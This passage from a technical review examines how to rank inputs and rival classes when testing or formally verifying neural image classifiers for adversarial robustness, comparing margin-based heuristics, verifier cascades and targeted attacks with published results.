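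In Xu and colleagues' comparison, neither method of weighting examples improved robustness over training without weights. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 38.16 per cent, compared with 53.20 per cent for standard adversarial training. TRADES had a robust accuracy of 50.14 per cent when examples were weighted by probabilistic margins and 54.28 per cent without the weights.

### Learning a margin from the features

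For their two weak networks, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a second network to predict the input margin from the features in the last hidden layer, and called its output a pseudo-margin. They took 5,000 training images, used an attack to estimate each one's distance to the boundary, and held back 1,000 for validation. The second network had five layers of 512 units and was trained to minimise squared error.

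| Network | Score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| MMA | Feature margin | 0.32 | 0.71 | 81% |
| MMA | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| DyART | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| DyART | Feature margin | 0.45 | 0.84 | 82% |
| DyART | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The feature margin barely helped, so unequal distances between the last layer's weight vectors were not the main problem. The pseudo-margin did much better with the same features, which means the features contained information about distance to the decision boundary that the logit margin did not capture. Even so, the pseudo-margin's τ for both networks was lower than the logit margin's τ for any of the other 17 networks.

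The pseudo-margin saves time overall only when there are many inputs to test. Suppose again that 40 per cent of the inputs are fragile and the tester wants to catch 95 per cent of them. For every 10,000 inputs, the pseudo-margin would save about 1,900 checks on the MMA network and 3,000 on the DyART network. If each of the 5,000 attacks used for training takes as long as a check, the time saved would match the time spent on those attacks at about 27,000 inputs for the MMA network and 17,000 for the DyART network. A smaller training sample would lower those figures but might also produce a worse ranking.

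The pseudo-margin also inherits errors from the attack. If the attack overestimates the distance for a certain kind of image, the second network will learn to overestimate it too. The second network also has to be retrained whenever the classifier's features change.

### Stability under augmentation

AGAT, the method of Asante and colleagues, uses a score called augmentation-based local stability (ALS). It makes an altered copy T(x) of each image, for example by flipping it, shifting it or erasing part of it, and calculates

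ALS(x) = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖₂ / (‖x − T(x)‖₂ + η),

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher score means that the logits are *less* stable. On CIFAR-10 after 16 passes through the training data, the median score was 0.239 and the 99th percentile was 0.693, so the score does vary between images.

Asante and colleagues prove that ALS never exceeds the local Lipschitz constant if the altered copy lies within the region considered. But flipping a photograph usually changes many pixels by far more than the 8/255 allowed in an attack. The score therefore describes a much larger neighbourhood than the one an attack searches, and it may miss the steepest direction in either neighbourhood.

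ALS also leaves out the size of the logit gap. Suppose input A has a gap of 40 that closes at a rate of 8 per unit of distance, and input B has a gap of 0.2 that closes at a rate of 2. A is 5 units from the boundary and B is 0.1 away, but a score that measures only the slope ranks A as the more fragile. Dividing the gap by ALS would account for both size and slope, giving a rough version of the gradient-normalised margin with a random alteration in place of the gradient.

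### Evidence from selecting training images

Asante and colleagues tested ALS as a rule for choosing which training images to attack. Ye, Wang and Bhandare had earlier proposed choosing images with small logit margins, in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025). Their method picks a quarter of each batch at random, and an image's chance of being picked falls as the absolute value of its true-class margin grows. A confidently misclassified image is therefore as unlikely to be picked as a confidently correct one. For the first two passes through the data, while the margins are still unreliable, every image has the same chance.

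AGAT instead attacks the images with the highest ALS scores. The table gives the resulting robust accuracy under PGD, in per cent. Asante and colleagues' selective methods attacked 20 per cent of each batch.

| Images attacked in training | Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
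| None | 11.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All | 38.02 | 36.09 | 14.21 | 8.81 |
| Random selection | 30.23 | 31.95 | 10.22 | 8.79 |
| Small logit margins | 40.25 | 31.92 | 12.83 | 5.85 |
| High ALS scores | not tested | 38.49 | 18.27 | 12.90 |

On CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues found that selecting by logit margin beat random selection by ten percentage points, but Asante and colleagues found no difference. In the later study, margin-based selection helped on CIFAR-100 and did worse than random selection on Tiny-ImageNet-200. The studies used slightly different networks and attacks. Asante and colleagues averaged three runs, while Ye and colleagues report one figure per method with no measure of variation.

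The time savings are also uncertain. Ye and colleagues describe their method as nearly twice as fast as attacking every image, but their CIFAR-10 training time fell from 255.62 to 198.53 minutes, a saving of 22 per cent. Asante and colleagues report that margin-based selection took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.73 for attacking every image and 16.13 for AGAT. Calculating the margin takes only a forward pass, so such a large increase probably comes from the implementation.

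None of this shows which score best predicts fragility. Attacking every training image covers all the fragile ones, yet it produced less robust networks than AGAT on three of the four image sets, so AGAT's advantage there can't come simply from finding more fragile images. A selection rule may help by leaving out images too hard to learn from, or by preserving accuracy on unaltered images. Training also changes the network at every step, so an image may stop being fragile because the rule selected it.

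A direct test would hold the logit margin fixed and check whether the new score adds information. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* did this for misclassification, using six mild alterations such as blur and a two-degree rotation. Among unaltered images with similar margins, the size of the change in the logits predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance. The result could be different for fragility, because fragility depends on the slope and misclassification need not. A tester can group the attacked sample by logit margin and check whether the fragile inputs in each group have higher ALS scores than the robust ones.

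## Choosing which inputs to give a verifier first

Feng and colleagues proposed the small-gap heuristic to save verification time. They used Reluplex, a verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, which could take hours on a single input. They first ran it on 100 random inputs to one ACAS Xu network at five perturbation limits. Reluplex tended to find counterexamples where the gap between the top two logits was small, and it took much longer to prove an input robust than to find a counterexample. A tester who wants many counterexamples should therefore start with small-gap inputs, which are more likely to have one.

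### Selecting inputs and searching around them

The method has three algorithms. The first sets a threshold by drawing 1,000 random inputs and keeping the smallest logit margin among them.

The second draws new random inputs until one has a margin below the threshold, raising the threshold by 10 per cent after a set number of failures. A new random input has, on average, about a one in 1,000 chance of having a margin below the smallest of 1,000 margins. This is equivalent to selecting roughly the ten images with the smallest margins from a test set of 10,000.

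The third algorithm is a greedy search that looks for a counterexample before the verifier starts:

1. Set the step size to half of a chosen maximum.
2. Change one number in the input at a time by the step size, and run the network on each altered copy.
3. If a copy is a counterexample, report it and stop.
4. If a copy has a smaller logit margin than the current point, move to that copy.
5. If no copy has a smaller margin, halve the step size. Once it falls below a chosen minimum, pass the input to the verifier.

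The search needs no gradients, but each round takes at least one forward pass per input value, so at least 5 for ACAS Xu and 784 for MNIST.

The published pseudocode fails to reset the flag that records a move, so after the first move the step size can't shrink and the search may run forever. It also overwrites the starting input with each move. A reimplementation should keep the original input, because the verifier checks the ball around that input and a counterexample must lie inside it.

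### Results with Reluplex

Feng and colleagues tested three ACAS Xu networks at five perturbation limits from 0.01 to 0.1. They also trained three MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 units and about 98 per cent accuracy, and tested them at three limits. For each network and limit, they compared random and selected inputs, with and without the greedy search. Each experiment ran for 24 hours, and they averaged the results of three repetitions.

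Each verification had a time limit of 20 minutes on ACAS Xu and 60 minutes on MNIST. Some of the random MNIST experiments finished only two or three inputs in 24 hours, which suggests that the limit applied to each rival class separately. If so, an MNIST input without a counterexample could take nine hours, one for each rival class.

The table gives the average share of inputs for which a run found a counterexample, and the total number of counterexamples found in 24 hours across all networks and limits.

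| Inputs | Greedy search | ACAS Xu, share | ACAS Xu, total | MNIST, share | MNIST, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 23.7% | 181 | 1.4% | 1 |
| Random | Yes | 25.1% | 192 | 7.7% | 3 |
| Selected | No | 91.9% | 2,118 | 86.9% | 463 |
| Selected | Yes | 96.5% | 5,150 | 91.5% | 935 |

On ACAS Xu, selection and greedy search together found about 28 times as many counterexamples as random inputs alone. This is because the combined method processed about five times as many inputs in the same time, and each input was about five and a half times as likely to yield a counterexample.

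In a second experiment, the team measured how long it took to find 50 counterexamples on the ACAS Xu networks. Selection alone was 4.2 to 62.7 times faster than using random inputs, and selection with greedy search was 9.8 to 194.2 times faster.

The greedy search helped little on random inputs. On selected inputs, it found about two-thirds of the ACAS Xu counterexamples without the verifier, Reluplex, and much of the reported gain in verification came from skipping those Reluplex runs.

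A run that reached its time limit counted as a failure, so the shares in the table may understate how many inputs are fragile. On one ACAS Xu network, the share for selected inputs without greedy search fell from 95 per cent at a radius of 0.01 to 59 per cent at 0.1. Inputs can't become less fragile as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every counterexample in a smaller one. Reluplex probably ran out of time more often on the larger balls. The experiments directly support the claim about search time, but they support the claim about fragility only to the extent that Reluplex could detect fragility within the time limit.

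A looser margin threshold led to counterexamples less often. On two ACAS Xu networks, Feng and colleagues compared a threshold set at the smallest of 100 random margins with one set one standard deviation below the mean. The looser threshold would admit about 16 per cent of inputs if margins were normally distributed. With the stricter threshold, 98.4 and 96.8 per cent of runs produced counterexamples, compared with 93.5 and 85.7 per cent with the looser one.

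The ACAS Xu figures may measure the stability of the worst-rated advisory instead of the best one. The paper defines the predicted class and the margin by the largest outputs and doesn't mention that the best ACAS Xu advisory has the lowest score. Even if the programs followed this definition, the comparison between random and selected inputs would be fair, provided that the selection and the Reluplex queries used the same convention.

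### Why stronger attacks gain less

Feng and colleagues also ran four attacks on 1,000 random and 1,000 selected inputs to the MNIST networks. They used DeepFool, a repeated version of FGSM, JSMA (which changes the pixels that most influence the output) and CW (which treats the search as an optimisation problem). The table gives success rates for some of the 21 settings.

| Attack | Steps | Random inputs | Selected inputs |
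|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 6 of size 0.01 | 7.1% | 58.5% |
| FGSM | 10 of size 0.02 | 92.2% | 93.3% |
| JSMA | 10 of size 1.0 | 16.5% | 55.9% |
| JSMA | 30 of size 1.0 | 70.9% | 86.5% |
| CW | 50 of size 0.001 | 14.1% | 48.8% |
| CW | 100 of size 0.002 | 45.6% | 73.2% |
| DeepFool | 1 | 5.5% | 56.1% |
| DeepFool | 2 | 40.3% | 91.7% |
| DeepFool | 3 | 90.3% | 93.4% |

An attack with a few small steps can move an input only a short distance, so it succeeds mainly on inputs close to the decision boundary. Selecting inputs by their logit gap supplies more of these. A stronger attack also reaches the boundary from farther away, so random inputs do almost as well as selected ones. If an attack already succeeds on 90.3 per cent of random inputs, no selection rule can raise its success rate by more than a factor of 1.11.

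DeepFool is a clear example because it does not limit the size of the change and can change the class of nearly any input to these networks in three steps. Two steps on selected inputs did slightly better than three steps on random inputs. For a strong attack, selection saved about one step per input but found few inputs that the attack would not have broken without it.

The paper's headline figure, an average 3.2-fold improvement, is the mean of 21 ratios that range from 1.01 to 10.3 and have a median of 2.3. The weakest attacks, which a tester would rarely choose for a serious evaluation, pull the mean up. The results for CW are also erratic. With steps of 0.001, its success rate on random inputs was 17.0 per cent after 100 steps but 9.2 per cent after 200.

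### Yield and importance

All these experiments measure yield, the number of counterexamples found per run or per hour. High yield helps a tester who needs one counterexample to refute a claim of robustness, or many to test a verifier, but it doesn't show that the counterexamples reveal serious faults.

Feng and colleagues show the MNIST images with the smallest margins and note that even people find them hard to recognise. They present this as support for the heuristic, but the ambiguity also makes the counterexamples less valuable. If a digit could be a 4 or a 9, and a small change switches the network's answer from one to the other, the new answer may not be wrong.

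Even a perfect classifier has counterexamples near its decision boundary. Suppose a classifier labels numbers between 0 and 1 as low or high, divides them correctly at 0.5, and has a logit margin that grows with distance from 0.5. At a perturbation limit of 0.01, every input between 0.49 and 0.51 has a counterexample. A random input has a 2 per cent chance of falling in that range, but the few inputs with the smallest margins in a random sample of 1,000 almost always do. Giving those inputs to the verifier would yield counterexamples nearly 100 per cent of the time, even though the classifier makes no mistakes.

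The same problem affects ACAS Xu, since its advice has to change somewhere between a weak left turn and a strong one. A counterexample at that point matters only if one of the two turns is unsafe there. The importance of a counterexample depends on how clear the original input is, how often similar inputs occur and how much harm the wrong class would do. The logit margin measures none of these, so the share of selected inputs that produce counterexamples is a biased estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use. A tester can ask people to label the images at the front of the queue, set aside those on which the labellers disagree, and keep the margin order for the rest.

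Counterexamples from nearly tied inputs may be nearly tied themselves, so rounding can decide whether they count. For their 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues recalculated the network's output for every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output met the condition for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. A tester should likewise rerun each counterexample in the software that will use the network.

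### Generated inputs and fixed test sets

A tester who can generate inputs has a practically unlimited supply with small margins, so every run can start from an input below the threshold. A fixed test set contains a limited number of such inputs. When the verifier checks the set in order of increasing margin, later checks should find counterexamples less often if the heuristic works. Once the verifier has checked the whole set, the order doesn't affect which counterexamples it has found, provided that each input had the same time limit.

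When generating new inputs is impractical, as it is for images, Feng and colleagues suggest selecting from existing ones. The tester would then see yields as high as those in their tables only at the start of the queue. The benefit for a fixed set depends on how far through the queue the tester goes, and the speed-ups for generated ACAS Xu inputs don't predict it.

Some tasks need an answer for every input, so sorting the inputs would not shorten them. For example, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computes the largest perturbation limit at which each of 1,000 MNIST test inputs is robust, to a precision of 0.001, by calling a verifier repeatedly at different limits, as in a binary search. If the verifier rules out a case for a large ball, that case is also impossible in any smaller ball with the same centre, so later calls can reuse the result. This made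 the task 1.3 times faster on average. The logit margin might still help in choosing which limit to try first, if a sample has shown how margins relate to distances on that network.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs on graphics processors. It propagates bounds through the network and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into smaller cases. Ladner and colleagues report that it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers wrote it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

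The table compares α,β-CROWN with the minimal tool SuperSimple, which uses PGD and bound propagation but never splits the problem.

| Test problem | Instances | α,β-CROWN: proofs | α,β-CROWN: counterexamples | SuperSimple: proofs | SuperSimple: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 54 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 139 | 38 | 0 | 35 |
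| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 27 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Three tools solved each ACAS Xu instance within 116 seconds. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change.

These instances are not a random sample. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems removed images that a fast bound method could prove, which explains why SuperSimple has no proofs there. For the transformers, they also removed images for which PGD found counterexamples. Another entrant, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, but Ladner and colleagues caution that this problem may not expose unsound verifiers, because few of its instances have known counterexamples.

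Methods that need little computation now find most of the counterexamples. Across the main track, SuperSimple found 1,007, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, though 662 of SuperSimple's came from a single set of small sentence classifiers. SuperSimple produced only 544 proofs, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Speeding up the search for counterexamples is therefore less useful than it was with Reluplex, and proofs take most of the remaining effort.

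That effort adds up over whole test sets. The competition report gives results for six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, each checked on 10,000 images with α,β-CROWN and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. Run one at a time, those checks alone would take almost 35 days. The share of checks that timed out ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the six networks.

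### Running cheap verifiers first

A cascade runs a fast verifier on every input and a slower, more precise one only on the inputs still undecided. NNV, another competition entrant, first samples inputs to look for a counterexample, then tries increasingly precise approximations, and finally runs an exact analysis. The greedy search run before Reluplex was an early version of this approach.

Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, studied cascades of incomplete verifiers. An input counts as robust as soon as any verifier proves it, so a cascade certifies at least as many inputs as its best member. Suppose the first verifier takes time T₁ per input and certifies a share s of the inputs, and the second takes T₂. The average time per input is

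T₁ + (1 − s) · T₂.

A first stage saves time if and only if the share of inputs it certifies, s, is larger than T₁/T₂, the ratio of its running time to that of the next stage.

Their fast verifier uses linear programming, which replaces each ReLU with a few linear constraints. The slow one uses semidefinite programming, which adds constraints on products of variables and gives tighter bounds. They tested both on two MNIST networks with a single hidden layer of 500 units, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1:

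| Network | Certified by fast verifier | Certified by slow verifier | Certified by cascade | Slow verifier, minutes per image | Cascade, minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a semidefinite method | 42% | 88% | 88% | 329 | 191 |
| Trained with a linear method | 82% | 88% | 88% | 329 | 59 |

The cascade reduced running time by 42 and 82 per cent, exactly the shares of images that the fast verifier certified. The reported times equal the slow verifier's average time multiplied by the share of images left over. They therefore omit the fast verifier's own time and count each leftover image as taking the average time. Those images may well be harder to verify, in which case the real saving would be smaller.

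Maleki and colleagues also split the slow verifier into stages by leaving out some constraints and adding them back only when needed. With a version that skips unhelpful stages, the total reduction reached 66 and 89.5 per cent. A badly chosen stage can waste time, however. In their results for the first network, the loosest stage took 104 minutes per image and certified 42 per cent of images, while the next took 152 minutes and certified 88 per cent. Running the second stage only on images the first had not certified would take an average of 192 minutes per image for both stages, 40 more than starting with the second.

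These running times are far from the state of the art, and the networks are tiny. But the condition for including a stage applies to any pair of verifiers, and a tester can check it with a small random sample.

### Ordering inputs when the aim is proof

Maleki and colleagues apply their verifiers in the same sequence to every input. They do not use logit margins to sort the inputs or to choose a starting stage. How best to combine the two methods is still an open question, though the mathematics of bound propagation suggests some answers.

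Bound propagation proves robustness when its lower bound on the gap between the predicted class's logit and every other logit is above zero. If the bounds are about equally loose for two inputs, the one with the larger logit margin is more likely to be proved robust. A tester who wants as many proofs as possible in a limited time would therefore do better to start with the largest margins rather than the usual smallest.

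If the attack and the bound method are fast enough to run on every input, the order matters only for the inputs they leave undecided. Suppose a tester has 1,000 images, an attack that takes one second per image and a bound method that takes a tenth of a second. Running both on every image takes less than 20 minutes. The attack breaks 300 images and the bound method proves 500 robust. The other 200 go to a complete verifier with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, so they could take up to 56 hours. In a ten-hour night, the verifier might finish as few as 36.

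For these 200 images, a small margin is weaker evidence of fragility than it was at the start, because the attack has already failed on them. Many may be only barely robust, and proving this can be slow, as one of the early ACAS Xu results showed. The cascade experiments also had their highest average running time at an intermediate perturbation limit, where more inputs were borderline. Starting with the largest margins is therefore a sensible default for the leftover images as well, unless the tester is specifically looking for counterexamples that the attack missed.

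A tester can also rank the leftover images by their lowest certified margin bound across the rival classes. This takes no extra computation, because the failed bound calculation already produced these bounds. A lowest bound of −0.1 means the proof was closer to success than one of −5. Unlike the logit margin, this score reflects how far the gap might shrink within the ball, but it also reflects how loose the bounds are. To compare the two scores, the tester can run the complete verifier on a random sample of the leftover images and check which score better predicts the ones it solves quickly.

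Stopping runs that are unlikely to finish can save more time than changing the order of runs. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) trained models to predict which runs would time out, and ended those runs early. This cut total running time by 64 per cent on average while certifying a comparable number of instances. The same reduction would cut the worst case in the example above from 56 hours to about 20.

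## Choosing which rival class to check first

For each input x, a verifier or attack also has to choose which wrong class to look for first. With K classes, local robustness can be checked separately for each of the K − 1 rivals to the original class i. The check for a rival j is whether any input within ε of x gives j a higher logit than i. The network is locally robust at x if no such input exists for any rival. A single such input shows that x is fragile, because i does not have the highest logit there, even if a third class scores higher than j.

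The order in which a verifier checks rival classes matters most when an input is fragile but only a few rivals can overtake the original class. Suppose a ten-class network has one such rival. If the verifier checks that rival first, it can find a counterexample and stop. Otherwise it may first have to prove that each of the other eight can't overtake, and a proof usually takes longer than finding a counterexample. With a hundred classes, it could need 98 such proofs. If the input is robust, the verifier must complete a proof for every rival, so the order doesn't change the number of proofs.

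The split also lets a tester leave out rival classes that don't matter. *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a dog for a cat may be acceptable but mistaking a dog for a car is not.

### The runner-up and the nearest class

The runner-up has the smallest gap to close, but a class with a larger gap can be nearer if its gap closes faster. For example, a runner-up that trails by 1 and gains 1 on the top class per unit of change in the input is 1 unit away, while a class that trails by 2 and gains 4 per unit is 0.5 units away.

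In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) compare the gap to a distance and the norm of its gradient to a speed. Dividing the gap by this norm gives the gradient-normalised margin.

Few studies have directly measured how often the runner-up is the nearest rival class. Cubuk and colleagues' figure of more than 95 per cent applies only to FGSM, which follows a single gradient direction. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues studied 289,244 adversarial examples that were built against one network and fooled another. The second network assigned 59.6 per cent of them to one of the two rival classes it scored highest for the unaltered image, and 71.1 per cent to one of the top four.

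That is far better than chance with 999 rivals, but it is only indirect evidence about which class is nearest. One of the two attacks allowed changes of up to 38/255, more than nine times the usual ImageNet limit, and an example built for one network may not cross the nearest boundary of another. A tester can measure the rate directly by running a minimum-perturbation attack against each rival on a sample of inputs and recording the logit rank of the rival that needs the smallest perturbation.

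### How attacks choose their targets

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) distinguishes three ways to choose a target: a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach, and the hardest. Only the easiest matters for local robustness, and finding it means attacking every wrong class.

Many attacks avoid this work by reducing the original class's lead over whichever rival is highest at the current point. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can fail, using a linear classifier with one input number and three classes. Increasing the input brings one rival closer to the original class, but not past it within the allowed range. Decreasing the input lets the other rival overtake. An attack that starts above the original input targets the first rival, so it moves to the upper edge of the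 range and fails. If half of all random starts fail this way, an attack that tries two starts succeeds 75 per cent of the time.

The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues runs PGD separately for each rival class j, reducing f_i − f_j. In the example it always succeeds. They prove that K − 1 runs are enough to find the worst point in the ball if the network is linear throughout the ball. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. An ordinary attack with two starts always succeeded when both rivals could overtake, but succeeded 92.39 per cent of the time when only one could. The choice of target therefore matters most when few rivals can overtake.

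On real networks, the benefit depended on how close to linear the network was. With the same number of gradient steps, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.05 per cent, compared with 44.51 for ordinary PGD. On their MNIST network, ordinary PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21 per cent, compared with 88.43 for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the MNIST network being less linear, which makes extra random starts more useful than extra targets. MultiTargeted can also target only the highest-scoring rivals. With just the top two, it clearly beat PGD on three of four CIFAR-10 networks.

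AutoAttack targets only the nine highest-scoring rivals, out of 99 on CIFAR-100 and 999 on ImageNet. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that tries the rivals in order of their probability on the unaltered image, which is also their logit order, and stops at the first success. The table gives accuracy under attack, in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

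| Test set | Top three rivals | Top three, ranked again after a PGD attack | Top nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.23 | 47.92 | 47.81 |
| SVHN | 52.45 | 51.97 | 51.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.92 | 23.57 | 23.51 |

On CIFAR-10, attacking all nine rival classes breaks 42 more of the 10,000 images than attacking just the three with the highest logits. Attacking three takes about a third of the time of attacking them all, and on CIFAR-100 about 3 per cent. Logit order is therefore a good way to choose a short list of targets, even if the runner-up is not always the nearest class.

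Gao and colleagues also tried ranking the rivals by their probabilities after a PGD attack. They describe the improvement as limited, but it recovers about three-quarters or more of what the short list loses on each test set. The new ranking probably helps because the gaps after the attack also reflect how fast each gap has been shrinking. It requires one more PGD run per image, so it suits a tester who needs an accurate figure from only a few targets.

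MALT, an attack by Melamed and colleagues, accounts for the slopes directly. It divides the gap by the gradient norm for each of the 100 highest-scoring rivals, then targets the nine it ranks as nearest. It succeeded on two ImageNet images where AutoAttack had failed, by targeting classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit.

Such cases were rare. Across five ImageNet networks, MALT's robust accuracy was 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points below AutoAttack's, a difference of one to three of the 5,000 test images. On four CIFAR-100 networks, the difference was at most 0.07 points. MALT was 3.4 to 5.2 times faster, but both methods attack nine targets, and most of the speedup comes from omitting AutoAttack's other three attacks.

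The sign of the score matters when reimplementing MALT. The published formula subtracts the original class's logit from the rival's, so the nearest rival has the score closest to zero, but the paper's lemma for linear classifiers mistakenly uses the minimum. The lemma also assumes ℓ2 changes, whereas the ℓ∞ limits in the experiments require the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

### Label affinity

The easiest rival class to reach may depend on the perturbation limit, which the logits at the original input don't take into account. Guo and colleagues therefore rank rivals by the range of values each one's logit can take over all inputs within that limit. Their method, eager falsification, first checks the rival that seems most likely to yield a counterexample.

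It obtains the ranges by symbolic interval propagation, which bounds each unit by linear expressions in the input values, so that some of the dependence between units survives from layer to layer. Let the original class have the range [l_i, u_i] and a rival the range [l_j, u_j]. The rival's label affinity is

u_j − l_i if u_j ≥ l_i, and −∞ otherwise.

In the second case, the rival's highest possible logit is below the original class's lowest, so the rival can't overtake and the method excludes it. The remaining rivals go to the verifier in descending order of affinity. Guo and colleagues work through an example in which the original class has the range [1, 14]:

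| Rival | Range | Affinity | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | [4, 24] | 24 − 1 = 23 | First |
| B | [−11, 0] | −∞, because 0 < 1 | Excluded |
| C | [−4, 8] | 8 − 1 = 7 | Second |

Since l_i is the same for every rival, affinity ranks the rivals by their upper bounds. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe the order this way in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, which presents an earlier version of the method.

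Affinity can make a rival look closer than it is, because the rival's highest logit and the original class's lowest may occur at different inputs. In the example, the original class's logit is the sum of two hidden units, h₁ + h₂, and rival C's is 2h₁. The original class leads C by h₂ − h₁, which is at least 1 throughout the region, so C can't overtake it despite having an affinity of 7. A certified margin bound computed on the gap itself can avoid much of this error, because the terms that the two logits share cancel. The example illustrates only the arithmetic, since with the same weights A's logit is higher than the supposed original class's throughout the region.

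The order can change with the perturbation limit. For one MNIST image of a 7, the network gives class 7 a probability of 72 per cent, class 3 a probability of 15 per cent and class 9 a probability of 6 per cent. Guo and colleagues report these orders, with ε apparently in units of 1/255:

| ε | Rivals, in the order of checking |
|---|---|
| Not used (probability order) | 3, 9, 2, 5, 8, 0, 1, 4, 6 |
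| 3 | None: all excluded |
| 5 | 3, 9, 2 |
| 7 | 9, 2, 3, 5, 0, 8, 1 |

At ε = 3, the bounds alone prove the network robust at this image. At ε = 5, the runner-up, class 3, still ranks first, but at ε = 7 it falls to third, behind 9 and 2. This doesn't prove that 9 is easier to reach than 3, because the upper bound for 9 may just be looser.

Guo and colleagues tested the ranking on six networks and 100 MNIST images by measuring how often each position in the order yielded a counterexample. The rate usually fell from the first position to the last. But in one network at ε = 3, the fourth-ranked rival yielded more counterexamples than the first, which they attribute to loose bounds. They compared the modified verifiers only with the originals, not with versions that check rivals in logit order, so it is unknown whether ranking by affinity works better than starting with the runner-up.

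### Excluding rivals and ordering them

Guo and colleagues added eager falsification to four verifiers. MIPVerify is complete and uses mixed-integer programming. Neurify refines its bounds step by step and is complete in theory, while DeepZ and DeepPoly are incomplete bound methods. The paper measures the gain as

acceleration = (T − T′) / T′ = T/T′ − 1,

where T is the original running time and T′ is the new time, including the sorting. An acceleration of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the new version takes half as long.

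The highest accelerations were 36.63 for MIPVerify, 4.55 for Neurify and 218 for DeepZ. DeepPoly gained little on fully connected networks and about as much as DeepZ on convolutional ones. The table gives some of the DeepZ results as plain ratios of the two times.

| Network | ε | Images proved robust | Original time (s) | New time (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 48 ReLUs | 1 | 96 of 99 | 19.22 | 1.43 | 13.4 |
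| Fully connected, 48 ReLUs | 5 | 54 of 99 | 19.50 | 16.21 | 1.2 |
| Fully connected, 48 ReLUs | 9 | 6 of 99 | 19.63 | 19.70 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 ReLUs | 1 | 100 of 100 | 136.49 | 5.05 | 27.0 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 ReLUs | 11 | 95 of 100 | 155.13 | 27.18 | 5.7 |
| Convolutional, 3,604 ReLUs | 25 | 29 of 100 | 203.17 | 208.57 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional, 5,704 ReLUs | 5 | 100 of 100 | 2,362.05 | 10.76 | 219.5 |

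The headline figure of 218 comes from the last row. The gain came from running a fast bound method before a slower one, as in the cascades of verifiers described earlier, and not from ordering the rivals. The bounds excluded every rival for every image, so there was nothing left to order. Sorting took 10.54 of the 10.76 seconds, and DeepZ took 0.22. Some of the published accelerations for this network at larger limits also do not match the listed times. At ε = 25, for example, the paper reports 0.02, but its formula gives 1.38.

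Neurify's results give a better idea of how much ordering contributes, because Neurify already excluded impossible rivals before the change. Guo and colleagues attribute its entire speedup, at most 4.55 times, to the new order. This may overstate the effect of ordering, because the gains were larger on convolutional networks at small ε, where few images are likely to be fragile and ordering can help little. Guo and colleagues also describe their own bound calculation as more efficient than Neurify's on larger networks, so part of the gain may come from faster bounds.

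At large ε, the ranges of the logits overlap so much that the method excludes almost no rivals, and so many rivals have counterexamples that the order of checking hardly matters. Ordering should help most at intermediate ε, where an input is fragile but only one or two rivals can overtake the predicted class.

### Ordering rivals when the aim is proof

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which α,β-CROWN runs PGD on the margin before it computes any bounds. If the attack fails, most of the remaining work is likely to be trying to prove that no counterexample exists.

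The order of checks can still save time at this stage, because one unproved rival leaves the whole input unproved. Suppose eight rivals take 100 seconds each to rule out and the ninth reaches its limit of 1,000 seconds without an answer. A verifier that checks the ninth last spends 1,800 seconds on an input it can't certify, while one that checks it first can stop after 1,000.

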